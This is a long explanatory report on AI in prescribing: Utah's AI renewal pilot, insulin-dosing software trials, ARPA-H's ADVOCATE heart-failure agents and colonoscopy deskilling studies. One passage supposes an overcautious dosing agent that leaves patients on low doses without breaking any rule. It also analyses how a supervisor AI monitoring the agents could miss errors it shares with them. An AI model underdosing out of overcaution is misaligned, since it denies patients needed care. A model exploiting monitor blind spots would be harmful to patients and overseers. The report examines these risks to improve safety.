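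The board's chair, Alan Smith, had been blunter at a meeting in March. "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," he said, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). At the same meeting, the Office's director told members that doctors could not opt their patients out, because only patients could make that choice.

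The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, and said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes. It also invited the board to look at the results.

The reply was a reasonable answer to the immediate danger. If a doctor approves each renewal, suspending the pilot mainly stops patients from using a service that doctors still check. But the board objected to letting an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's assessment, and Phase One doesn't test that. The reply is less reassuring about Phase Two, when a doctor may not read the case until the patient is already taking the drug. KUER noted that the reply also doesn't give the outside experts' overall conclusions.

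Mello is more sympathetic to the pilot in her critique, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. She accepts that it may be a promising way to improve access to medicines, but argues that it launched with little evidence of the AI's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the results. She also asks who is accountable for errors. According to TechTarget, she is also concerned about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an AI tool after its adoption without the scrutiny the original tool received.

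The state has partly answered her. It promised in January to share its findings and has since published the five-month results. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the Office said in June it was exploring the use of outside auditors. Having ten volunteers check the company's figures is better than having no one do so, but it is not yet an independent evaluation of how patients fared.

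Mello also warns that automated renewal could remove a reason for patients to see their doctor. Doctors sometimes use an expiring prescription to bring in a patient who also needs a blood pressure check or a cancer screening. These patients could miss this care even if the AI made every renewal decision correctly.

### What happens when nobody renews the prescription

If a prescription runs out, the patient's dose falls to zero. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency doctor describes a woman in her 60s who had run out of blood pressure tablets days earlier and couldn't see her own doctor for weeks. She waited four hours in the emergency department for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The emergency doctor still opposes the pilot, arguing that it removes doctors from care instead of making them easier to see.

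The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argues that critics compare the AI with an ideal doctor, when in practice a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little review of recent test results. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can already refill many prescriptions without contacting the prescriber, using only the pharmacy's records.

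The best argument for the pilot is probably that an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement if many doctors already renew prescriptions without checking kidney function. But the Office admits that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past records are also most useful for long-term illness, which is the pilot's focus.

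Access might not require giving up those records. The Office considered letting the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's medical record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It rejected this partly because the rule would restrict access for people with no regular doctor. But those people could have taken the free appointment, so the rule would mainly have excluded people who refused one. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two options and record why any patients decline.

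How much the pilot improves access is also unknown. Supporters cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but faster renewals won't address all the reasons for this, since many people stop because of cost or side effects, or forget. About three months in, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The best test would be to randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal, then compare how many days they went without their tablets, how often they took an unsuitable dose and how many needed hospital care.

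Utah is expanding its programme before those results exist. By June, it also had an agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI to process refills of some mental health drugs, according to Reason. In October, it announced another renewal pilot, run by August AI, which also is not allowed to change doses. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar move from reviewing refills before patients get them to reviewing them afterwards. August AI will need written permission from regulators before it reduces human oversight, according to HealthDay.

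Another company, Nolla Health, can go further and write new prescriptions, though only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. It met with the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors will approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. Even if they find no serious errors in those 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

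## AI agents that adjust heart failure and diabetes drugs between visits

Utah's renewal software is not allowed to change doses. In a small randomised trial that began at Stanford University in 2021, software on a smart speaker adjusted patients' insulin doses and told them at home how much to take. A US government programme now aims to have AI agents adjust heart failure drugs. A single change to these drugs can depend on blood pressure, potassium and kidney function.

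### A smart speaker that adjusted insulin

In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily, long-acting insulin. Sixteen received an Amazon smart speaker with the researchers' voice software. Clinicians adjusted insulin as usual for the other 16, whose speakers only reminded them to fill in an online log.

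Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range for fasting glucose and instructions for changing the dose. The patient then spent about two minutes a day telling the speaker their glucose and how much insulin they had taken, and the software used the clinician's instructions to give the next dose. For example, a protocol might add 2 units if fasting glucose stayed above target for three days, and subtract 4 after a low reading. The AI handled only the conversation, and fixed rules based on published guidelines set the dose. Clinicians could see the data at any time, but the software changed doses within the limits they had set without needing their approval for each change.

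| Result over eight weeks | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach target glucose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with controlled glucose at the end | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of low glucose, none severe | 11 | 10 |

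Nayak and colleagues call the first result the time to the "optimal insulin dose", but they measured when glucose reached its target, not when the dose stopped changing.

Both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times, so the software's advantage probably came mostly from changing the dose more often. Clinicians still adjusted the plan for 4 of the 16 patients, three times to change settings such as the maximum dose and once to raise the dose itself.

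The adherence result is weaker than it looks because a blank log could mean that a patient skipped the insulin or only that they didn't record it. In the usual-care group, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points around an average of 50%, so many patients logged nearly everything and many logged almost nothing, though some of the latter may have been taking their insulin. Glucose also rose in this group, which makes the software look better than it would against good usual care. Following 16 patients for eight weeks also can't show whether severe low blood sugar is rare.

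### From the trial to a product

Nayak and his co-author Sharif Vakili founded the company UpDoc, according to Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*. The FDA's clearance of its insulin software appeared in December 2025, and the company announced it the following June, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). UpDoc (2026) describes the product as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" and says four health systems have started using it. The language model talks to the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

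FDA cleared the product without requiring a new trial. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". FDA reviewed the product's software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, then judged it equivalent to an earlier insulin system, d-Nav. FDA also approved some types of future change in advance, such as a higher maximum dose or doses based on carbohydrates, provided the same inputs always produce the same dose.

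The Stanford trial tested an older system that ran on Amazon's Alexa, so it is useful background but can't show how accurately UpDoc's language model records what patients tell it.

Another trial shows that it also matters whether patients accept the advice. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a test of ABC4D, software that adapts mealtime insulin doses to the individual, in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. Participants used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary dose calculator for another 12. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and their glucose control was no better with ABC4D. Unlike an insulin pump, which delivers the dose it calculates, software that advises patients at home can help only if they take the dose.

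### Why heart failure, and what the government has funded

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. Patients often take several drugs, and clinicians start many of them at low doses and raise them in steps. If a patient needs two increases in each of four drugs, making one increase at each three-monthly visit takes two years, while making one every two weeks takes 16 weeks. Doctors can change more than one drug at a visit, and some clinics have nurses or pharmacists who adjust doses by phone. Patients who live far from a clinic may have neither option, and without an AI agent their doses may stay the same.

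This is the best argument for ADVOCATE, a programme that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched in January 2026. ARPA-H said when it announced the awards in September that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist and that more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. The Stanford trial offers some support, because patients using the software had over four times as many dose changes with the same number of visits. But those patients could measure their own glucose at home, whereas several heart failure drugs require blood tests after a dose increase, so someone still has to take the blood and send it to a laboratory.

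ADVOCATE has goals, contracts and planned trials, but no clinical results yet. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies will build agents for heart failure:

- Atman Health will connect a decision engine based on medical evidence to a voice interface, which chooses the questions most likely to be useful for each patient.
- Tempus AI will extend its existing patient app, Olivia, to monitor patients continuously and run a deeper analysis when their health changes meaningfully. Tempus (2026) says the agent will be able to deliver care "Without Direct Human Intervention".
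- UpDoc will separate the conversation from the authority to act. Rules built by clinicians will check every action the AI proposes against approved protocols before it happens.

UpDoc's heart failure design appears to give the AI more responsibility than its insulin product. In the insulin product, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, whereas in the heart failure agent, as ARPA-H describes it, rules check what the AI proposes. If the rules allow either a small increase or no change, the AI chooses between them.

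The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by about September 2028. FDA could still refuse or ask for more evidence. The original call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), set targets of less than 5% serious errors in the first year and less than 3% in the second. If these targets applied to each dosing decision, an agent could make 29 serious errors in 1,000 decisions and still meet the second-year target. ARPA-H later narrowed the agent's role to heart failure, among other changes to the call, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, so the targets in the contracts may differ.

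### One dose increase, step by step

The following example illustrates how a rule check could work. The patient and the limits are invented, and UpDoc's real protocol may be different.

A woman with heart failure takes 5 mg of enalapril twice a day. The drug relaxes blood vessels, which makes it easier for the heart to pump. It also lowers blood pressure, can reduce kidney function, and makes the body retain potassium. Too much potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

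The agent asks whether she has felt dizzy or started any new medicines. It collects a week of blood pressure readings from her home monitor and her latest blood test results from her medical record. The language model then proposes the next step in the protocol, 10 mg twice a day, and a rule-based check compares her results with the limits.

| Measurement | Limit for any increase | Before the increase | Ten days later |
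|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | At least 100 | 118 | 108 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | No higher than 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Kidney filtration rate (mL/min) | At least 30 | 58 | 44 |

All three results pass, so the agent sends the new prescription and orders another blood test. If the language model had proposed 100 mg by mistake, the rules would have blocked it because the protocol allows only 10 mg.

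Ten days later, her potassium is 5.7. The rules would now block a further increase, but her current dose may already be too high. So the protocol also needs a rule that sends this result to a clinician immediately, even if the language model hasn't proposed a change.

The rules depend on the information they receive. Suppose the woman had switched to a low-sodium salt substitute after her first blood test. Many of these products contain potassium. If the agent never asked about salt, or the language model didn't record her answer, the dose increase would pass all three checks.

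A check on proposed actions also can't catch the AI's failure to propose an action that a patient needs. An overcautious agent could leave every patient on a low dose without breaking a rule, and low doses that nobody raises are one of the main problems ADVOCATE is supposed to solve.

### Software that checks other software

ARPA-H plans to monitor the agents with a second AI system, called the supervisor. According to its call for proposals, the agency wants to end the practice of having clinicians "review and approve model outputs" before treatment. The supervisor would instead examine what the patient tells the agent, what the agent intends to do and the risk of doing nothing. It would then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions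 (FAQs)* says that "more automation is preferred" for both the agents and the supervisor.

Stanford University will build the supervisor with three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters for outliers, the second applies rules, and the third is an AI agent that researches a case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. In the enalapril example, the first stage might flag a dose of 100 mg, or a sudden doubling in how often the dosing agent raises doses. The second could flag a dose increase for a patient whose potassium was 5.7. If the dosing agent had written that the patient's kidney function was stable, the third could check that claim against her past results and find the fall from 58 to 44.

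The third stage could be the most useful, but it may not examine every case. If the supervisor sends it only cases that the earlier stages flag, an ordinary-looking mistake will never reach it. An increase from 5 to 10 mg of enalapril is ordinary, as 2.0 units of insulin was. The third stage may also have little time for in-depth research, because ARPA-H originally aimed for the supervisor to respond in under a second by the second year. An enalapril increase can usually wait an hour, so the programme could reasonably let the audit finish before the prescription goes out.

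The supervisor may also share some of the agent's errors. ARPA-H wants separate teams to develop and train the two systems, partly so that the supervisor doesn't simply agree with the agent. This should help with mistakes that come from one company's training methods. However, ARPA-H's call excludes building a new foundation model (the large, general-purpose model underlying such systems), so both teams will start from existing ones. If they choose the same model, or two trained on similar text, both systems could misinterpret the same sentence. They may also use the same guidelines and medical record. If the record contains another patient's potassium result, the supervisor could approve the increase even if its reasoning is perfect.

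In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are seriously wrong. A supervisor that catches 95% of the errors misses 15. But if 100 of the errors come from false information that both systems accept, and the supervisor catches 95% of the other 200, it misses 110, about seven times as many. Testing the supervisor on cases with accurate records would not reveal these additional misses.

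Outsiders could look for such weaknesses more easily if they could inspect the software. ADVOCATE's manager hopes the supervisor will be open source but expects the heart failure agents to be proprietary, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

### What staff would still review

Clinicians would decide which patients get an agent, and ARPA-H says in its call for proposals that it expects health systems to require a clinician's approval for high-risk decisions. Staff would also handle the cases that either AI system passes to them, which could be a lot of work. In the example above, if the supervisor also wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,700 sound decisions, clinicians would receive 485 false alarms along with the 190 real errors. If the supervisor put an agent into safe mode, a clinic might suddenly have to manage hundreds of patients who had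 relied on it.

Staff who reviewed only the flagged cases would never find the 110 errors that the supervisor missed, so they would also have to check a random sample of unflagged cases. About 1.2% of the unflagged cases would be wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain roughly one error on average. To find it, the reviewer would need information that neither system had, and might have to phone the patient to ask what they were actually taking, or repeat a blood test.

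### What the planned trials can show

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. Under the original plan, it would compare the agents with cardiologists, first on synthetic data and later with people using the agents. Large randomised trials would come after month 24. If that timetable holds, companies will have to apply to the FDA before those trials produce results, although the FDA could require other clinical studies first.

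Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to run one of the trials with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres in Northern California. An agent will help half the patients and their doctors make treatment decisions, and the other half will receive routine care with standard decision tools. Kaiser says its agents will work with "appropriate cardiologist oversight". If a cardiologist approves each dose, the trial will test advisory dosing, and a good result won't show that an agent can safely change doses without approval.

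Kaiser's patients also belong to a health system with cardiologists, so the trial will provide little evidence about counties that have none. Duke University will lead tests at five other health systems and at rural sites. Manesh Patel, the project's technical lead, says in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof". The consortium will evaluate the agents and their supervisors.

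Neither announcement describes a comparison with nurses or pharmacists who adjust doses by phone under the same protocol. A trial with that comparison could separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of having anyone adjust the drugs between visits. But in places that can't recruit nurses or pharmacists for this work, an agent might be worth using even if it did slightly worse.

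## Clinical skill after delegation: what has been measured

When a clinic's AI agent for heart failure shuts down or a ward's insulin software crashes, staff need to be able to adjust the drugs themselves. Many clinicians expect this skill to fade once software does the daily work, but little research has tested whether it does. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where three studies tracked how well doctors performed without AI after their clinics had introduced it.

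### Four dosing skills

Doctors learn to estimate a dose by choosing one and seeing what happens. A doctor who orders 12 units of insulin in the evening and sees a glucose of 65 mg/dL the next morning learns that 12 was too much for that patient. If software chose the 12, the doctor sees the same 65 but has no estimate of their own to correct. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes this kind of loss as fewer opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. An experienced doctor might become slower and less accurate at choosing doses, and a trainee might see thousands of good doses without choosing any of them.

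Spotting an implausible dose depends on knowing what is normal. Someone who has worked out many correction doses knows at a glance that 20 units is far too much for a patient who uses 45 units a day (at 40 mg/dL per unit, it would lower glucose by 800 mg/dL). This skill may last longer than the ability to estimate doses, because clinicians still see doses on the screen. But their sense of what is normal would come from what the software usually recommends, so they might notice a sudden 20-unit dose and miss that the program had gradually started to give everyone 15% too much.

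The third skill is adjusting a dose for an unusual patient, such as someone whose kidneys are failing. Software that handles the routine cases could give doctors more time for these patients, but it could also leave doctors without routine cases to compare them with. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a literature review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), cites a similar worry that pathologists who see only difficult samples will lose their familiarity with common ones.

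Staff who take over when the software fails need all of these skills at once. One doctor working out insulin doses for 30 patients on a ward, at five minutes per dose, would need two and a half hours. Staff also have to find out what the software had already given, as pump users do when a pump stops.

All this is hypothetical. The trials of insulin advice in Shanghai, the anaemia studies and the sepsis experiments measured patients' results or clinicians' responses to advice. None tested the same clinicians' unaided dosing before and after months of using the software, so they can't show whether anyone lost the ability to dose.

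### Lower detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor searches.

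*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI, and the equipment switched it on or off automatically, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

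When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). That ratio would lower a 28.4% chance of a detected adenoma to about 21.5%, close to the unadjusted 22.4%.

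### What else changed at the clinics

The adjustment covers only what the clinics recorded, and other conditions changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. Doctors may also have hurried. The researchers didn't have data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, and this would have helped to show whether they did.

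The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The same increase over the earlier rate of 28.4% would have brought detection with AI to about 36%, but it was 25.3%. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection with and without AI. Another is that doctors searched less carefully whether or not they were using AI, and the AI made up for some of the missed adenomas. The study's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

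The study's other outcomes are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections, including that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas per colonoscopy or the detection of advanced adenomas. Adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, and the confidence interval only just included no change. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

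The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason for AI to affect women more, so a few doctors may have had unusually high rates in autumn or low rates in winter. Still, only four of the 19 doctors had a higher rate afterwards, and detection fell at all four clinics. In their reply to critics, the researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

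Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill after 27 years, especially when they were still using it on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but the cause affects what a hospital should do. A reminder may be enough for a doctor who has stopped searching carefully, but one who has forgotten how to search needs retraining.

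### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

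| Study and doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Later unaided detection | When the later period took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While AI was in use on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the clinic removed AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the clinic removed AI |

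Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between its two periods without AI. Six of the 13 doctors detected less after the AI was removed, five detected more and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years after the study began, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The Norwegian study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss smaller growths, only the Polish measure would detect the problem.

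Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear after clinicians have worked without AI for a while. This would be only partly reassuring for dosing, because a hospital whose software crashes for an afternoon is in the same position as the Polish clinics, where staff used AI one day and had to work without it the next.

The third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), comes from a single centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients over three years, half of them examined without AI. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates did particularly well, while those with low rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But as Pedersen and colleagues point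 out, doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, and the study can't show how much they would have improved without the AI.

### From finding polyps to choosing doses

Of the four dosing skills, spotting an implausible dose is the most similar to finding an adenoma during a colonoscopy. A pharmacist checking 200 orders a day for software errors and a doctor watching the bowel wall are both looking for something rare among many normal cases, and both do worse if they expect a computer to find it.

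Skill at estimating doses might decline less than skill at detecting polyps, because the tasks differ in time pressure and feedback. A doctor who has forgotten a formula can look it up, ask a pharmacist and take a few minutes to think, whereas an endoscopist has to notice a polyp while it is on the screen. A wrong insulin dose also usually shows up in the next few glucose readings, but an endoscopist doesn't find out about a missed polyp the same day.

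Dosing skill could also decline more than the Polish doctors' skill did. Those doctors still did the whole examination themselves with the AI on, and it only marked places to look. Dosing software does the entire calculation, so a doctor who clicks "accept" hasn't practised any of it. The size of the Polish effect therefore doesn't predict what will happen to dosing skill, and the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline.

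### Predicted losses and measured ones

Most of the literature on deskilling reports what people think will happen. Natali and colleagues searched three databases, followed up citations and found 22 publications that dealt directly with AI and deskilling in healthcare. Six were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They identified 17 concerns in these publications, including poorer clinical judgment, weaker manual skills and an inability to challenge the software. The number of authors who share a concern doesn't measure how likely it is to come true. Natali and colleagues also say that researchers lack clear measures of deskilling and often confuse losing skills with failing to acquire them.

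Some evidence cited for deskilling instead measures automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when it is wrong. The review mentions an experiment in which junior doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) less accurately when a computer had labelled them wrongly. The experiment doesn't show that the doctors had become worse at reading electrocardiograms on their own.

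In interviews, clinicians can describe changes that tests have not yet measured. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians describe becoming less sharp at planning and checking work by hand. One physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes feeling self-doubt when disagreeing with it. These accounts deserve attention, but people are poor judges of their own skill, and someone who hasn't done a task for a year may feel rusty and still do it well.

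There is better evidence that a lack of practice, whatever its cause, can harm clinical skill. Natali and colleagues cite a review of empirical studies that found a marked decline in trainees' accuracy and speed at procedures when they had less hands-on training. Studies of procedures done by hand can't show how much practice a doctor needs to keep dosing insulin safely.

### Learning from software and letting skills go

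Software could also teach clinicians. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about electrocardiograms, some clinicians feared that juniors would stop practising interpretation. Others hoped that AI could highlight the relevant part of a recording and explain it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion paper, argues that AI will augment doctors' abilities.

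The Norwegian study tested part of this idea. Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to find more polyps with AI and to keep the improvement afterwards. Among the less experienced doctors, the detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the AI. After the clinic removed it, their rate was 36.3%, which was no longer significantly higher than at the start once the researchers accounted for differences between patients. The study therefore did not clearly show that these doctors had learned to find more polyps on their own.

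Dosing software might teach better if doctors had to enter their own dose before seeing its recommendation. Suppose a trainee enters 12 units of insulin and the software recommends 8, predicting a morning glucose of 70 after 12 units and 125 after 8. The trainee takes the advice, and the next day's reading is 130. She has learned that her estimate was too high and roughly why. If the software had shown 8 at the start, she would probably have accepted it and learned much less.

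Clinicians may not need to preserve every skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other work. They compare this to relying on calculators and autopilots. They argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is unavailable or misleading.

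Dosing skills can reasonably be sorted by how much clinicians still need them. Few clinicians need to calculate an exponential curve for active insulin by hand, because a printed table or a second calculator can replace the software. Nurses do need to notice when a patient's condition doesn't fit the glucose reading. Estimating a dose falls between the two. A hospital might not need every doctor to do it quickly, but it needs enough people on each shift who can, and they are also the most likely to notice a bad recommendation.

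### Unaided practice and testing

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI and structured tests for trainees. In aviation, the FAA has already urged airlines to make sure pilots regularly fly by hand, according to Natali and colleagues.

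The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the simplest of these proposals, which is to switch the AI off now and then. After AI was introduced, 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) were still done without it. The doctors' detection fell during this period, even though they were getting far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If AI caused the fall, occasional practice without it is not enough. Practice may work only if clinicians also find out how well they did.

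Unaided practice on real patients also gives them worse care if the software doses better than the doctor. Natali and colleagues report the same difficulty in neurosurgery, where the duty to offer the best available treatment makes it hard to insist on manual work. Simulation avoids this problem but takes staff away from the ward.

An easier option is to have doctors enter their own dose before the software shows its recommendation. Natali and colleagues cite a similar proposal for mammograms, in which the AI's answer appears only after the human has decided. The patient still benefits from the software, and the doctor gets practice and feedback. Doing this for every order would lose much of the time the software saves, but a hospital could require it for one order in ten. A doctor who confirms 40 doses a day would then work out four of them, or about 80 in a month of 20 working days. Busy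 doctors might type any number to reach the next screen, so someone would have to check how close their first answers were.

Testing is probably the more urgent step because nobody can tell whether skill has declined without a baseline. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that deskilling is easier to detect than other failures, since earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Endoscopists have such records because clinics routinely track their detection rates. Few hospitals are likely to have similar records of how accurately each doctor doses insulin, and they can't collect a baseline once everyone uses the software.

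### A trial that could settle the question for dosing

A convincing trial would randomly assign hospitals to one of three arrangements for a year: dosing insulin as before, using software that shows its recommendation immediately, or using the same software but having doctors write their own dose before seeing the recommendation for one order in ten. Assigning whole hospitals would keep doctors from working under different arrangements on different wards. The hospitals without software would show how much skill changes over a year without it, which none of the colonoscopy studies could do.

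Each doctor would take a test without software at the start, after six months and after a year. A panel of specialists would set the acceptable doses in advance.

| Skill | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a dose | 20 ordinary patients | Share of doses within 20% of the panel's |
| Spotting an implausible dose | 20 written orders, 4 of them unsafe | Unsafe orders stopped, and safe ones stopped by mistake |
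| Adjusting for an unusual patient | 10 patients, such as some with failing kidneys | Share of doses the panel accepts |
| Taking over | Simulated crash with 8 patients | Safe doses ordered within an hour |

A test shows what doctors can do when they are trying. To find out what they do on an ordinary day, every hospital would also choose one day a month when doctors set doses without software and a pharmacist checks each order before the nurse gives the drug. If doctors kept their test scores but the pharmacist had to correct more orders, the problem would be inattention rather than lost ability.

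A standard formula gives the approximate size of the trial:

doctors per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of scores)² ÷ (smallest difference worth finding)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the smallest fall that matters is 5 points, each group needs 63 doctors. Doctors in the same hospital tend to have similar scores, which raises the number to about 91 under a fairly typical assumption (a correlation of 0.05, with ten doctors per hospital). Ten hospitals per group would be enough, or 300 doctors across three groups, compared with 19 in Poland and 13 in Norway.

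The trial should report results separately for trainees and experienced doctors, which would require about twice as many doctors. Deskilling would appear as a fall in experienced doctors' scores. Trainees' scores will probably rise in every group, so never-skilling would appear as a smaller rise in hospitals with software. Pharmacists and nurses could take the test of written orders, since catching unsafe doses is a large part of their job.

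At the end of the year, the hospitals with software would stop using it for four weeks, keeping the same pharmacist checks, and then test everyone again. If scores had fallen but recovered within those weeks, a hospital could use a short refresher course to prepare staff for a planned software replacement. It would still need staff on every shift with recent practice in setting doses without the software, in case the system crashed without warning.

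## Who answers for an unreviewed dose: prescribers' views and the law

A doctor who has kept their dosing skills still can't stop a wrong dose that reaches the patient before they see it, and they may be blamed if it causes harm. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US prescribers when they would let AI prescribe alone and who should answer for the results. Three-quarters were doctors, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

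### What prescribers would allow

Few of the prescribers surveyed supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for those with them. Most respondents (86%) already used AI at work, so lack of contact with it doesn't explain the low support.

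Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not apply to US prescribers in general. LaRocco and colleagues also think the subject probably attracted people with negative views. Responses to the Chinese survey were much more favourable, but its questions were about AI that needs a doctor's approval.

The researchers then described an agent that stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. In response, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. The question offered no answer for people who opposed AI prescribing altogether, and many of them probably chose this one, so 67.4% can't be taken as the share who would permit it with the safeguard.

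### What calibrated confidence means

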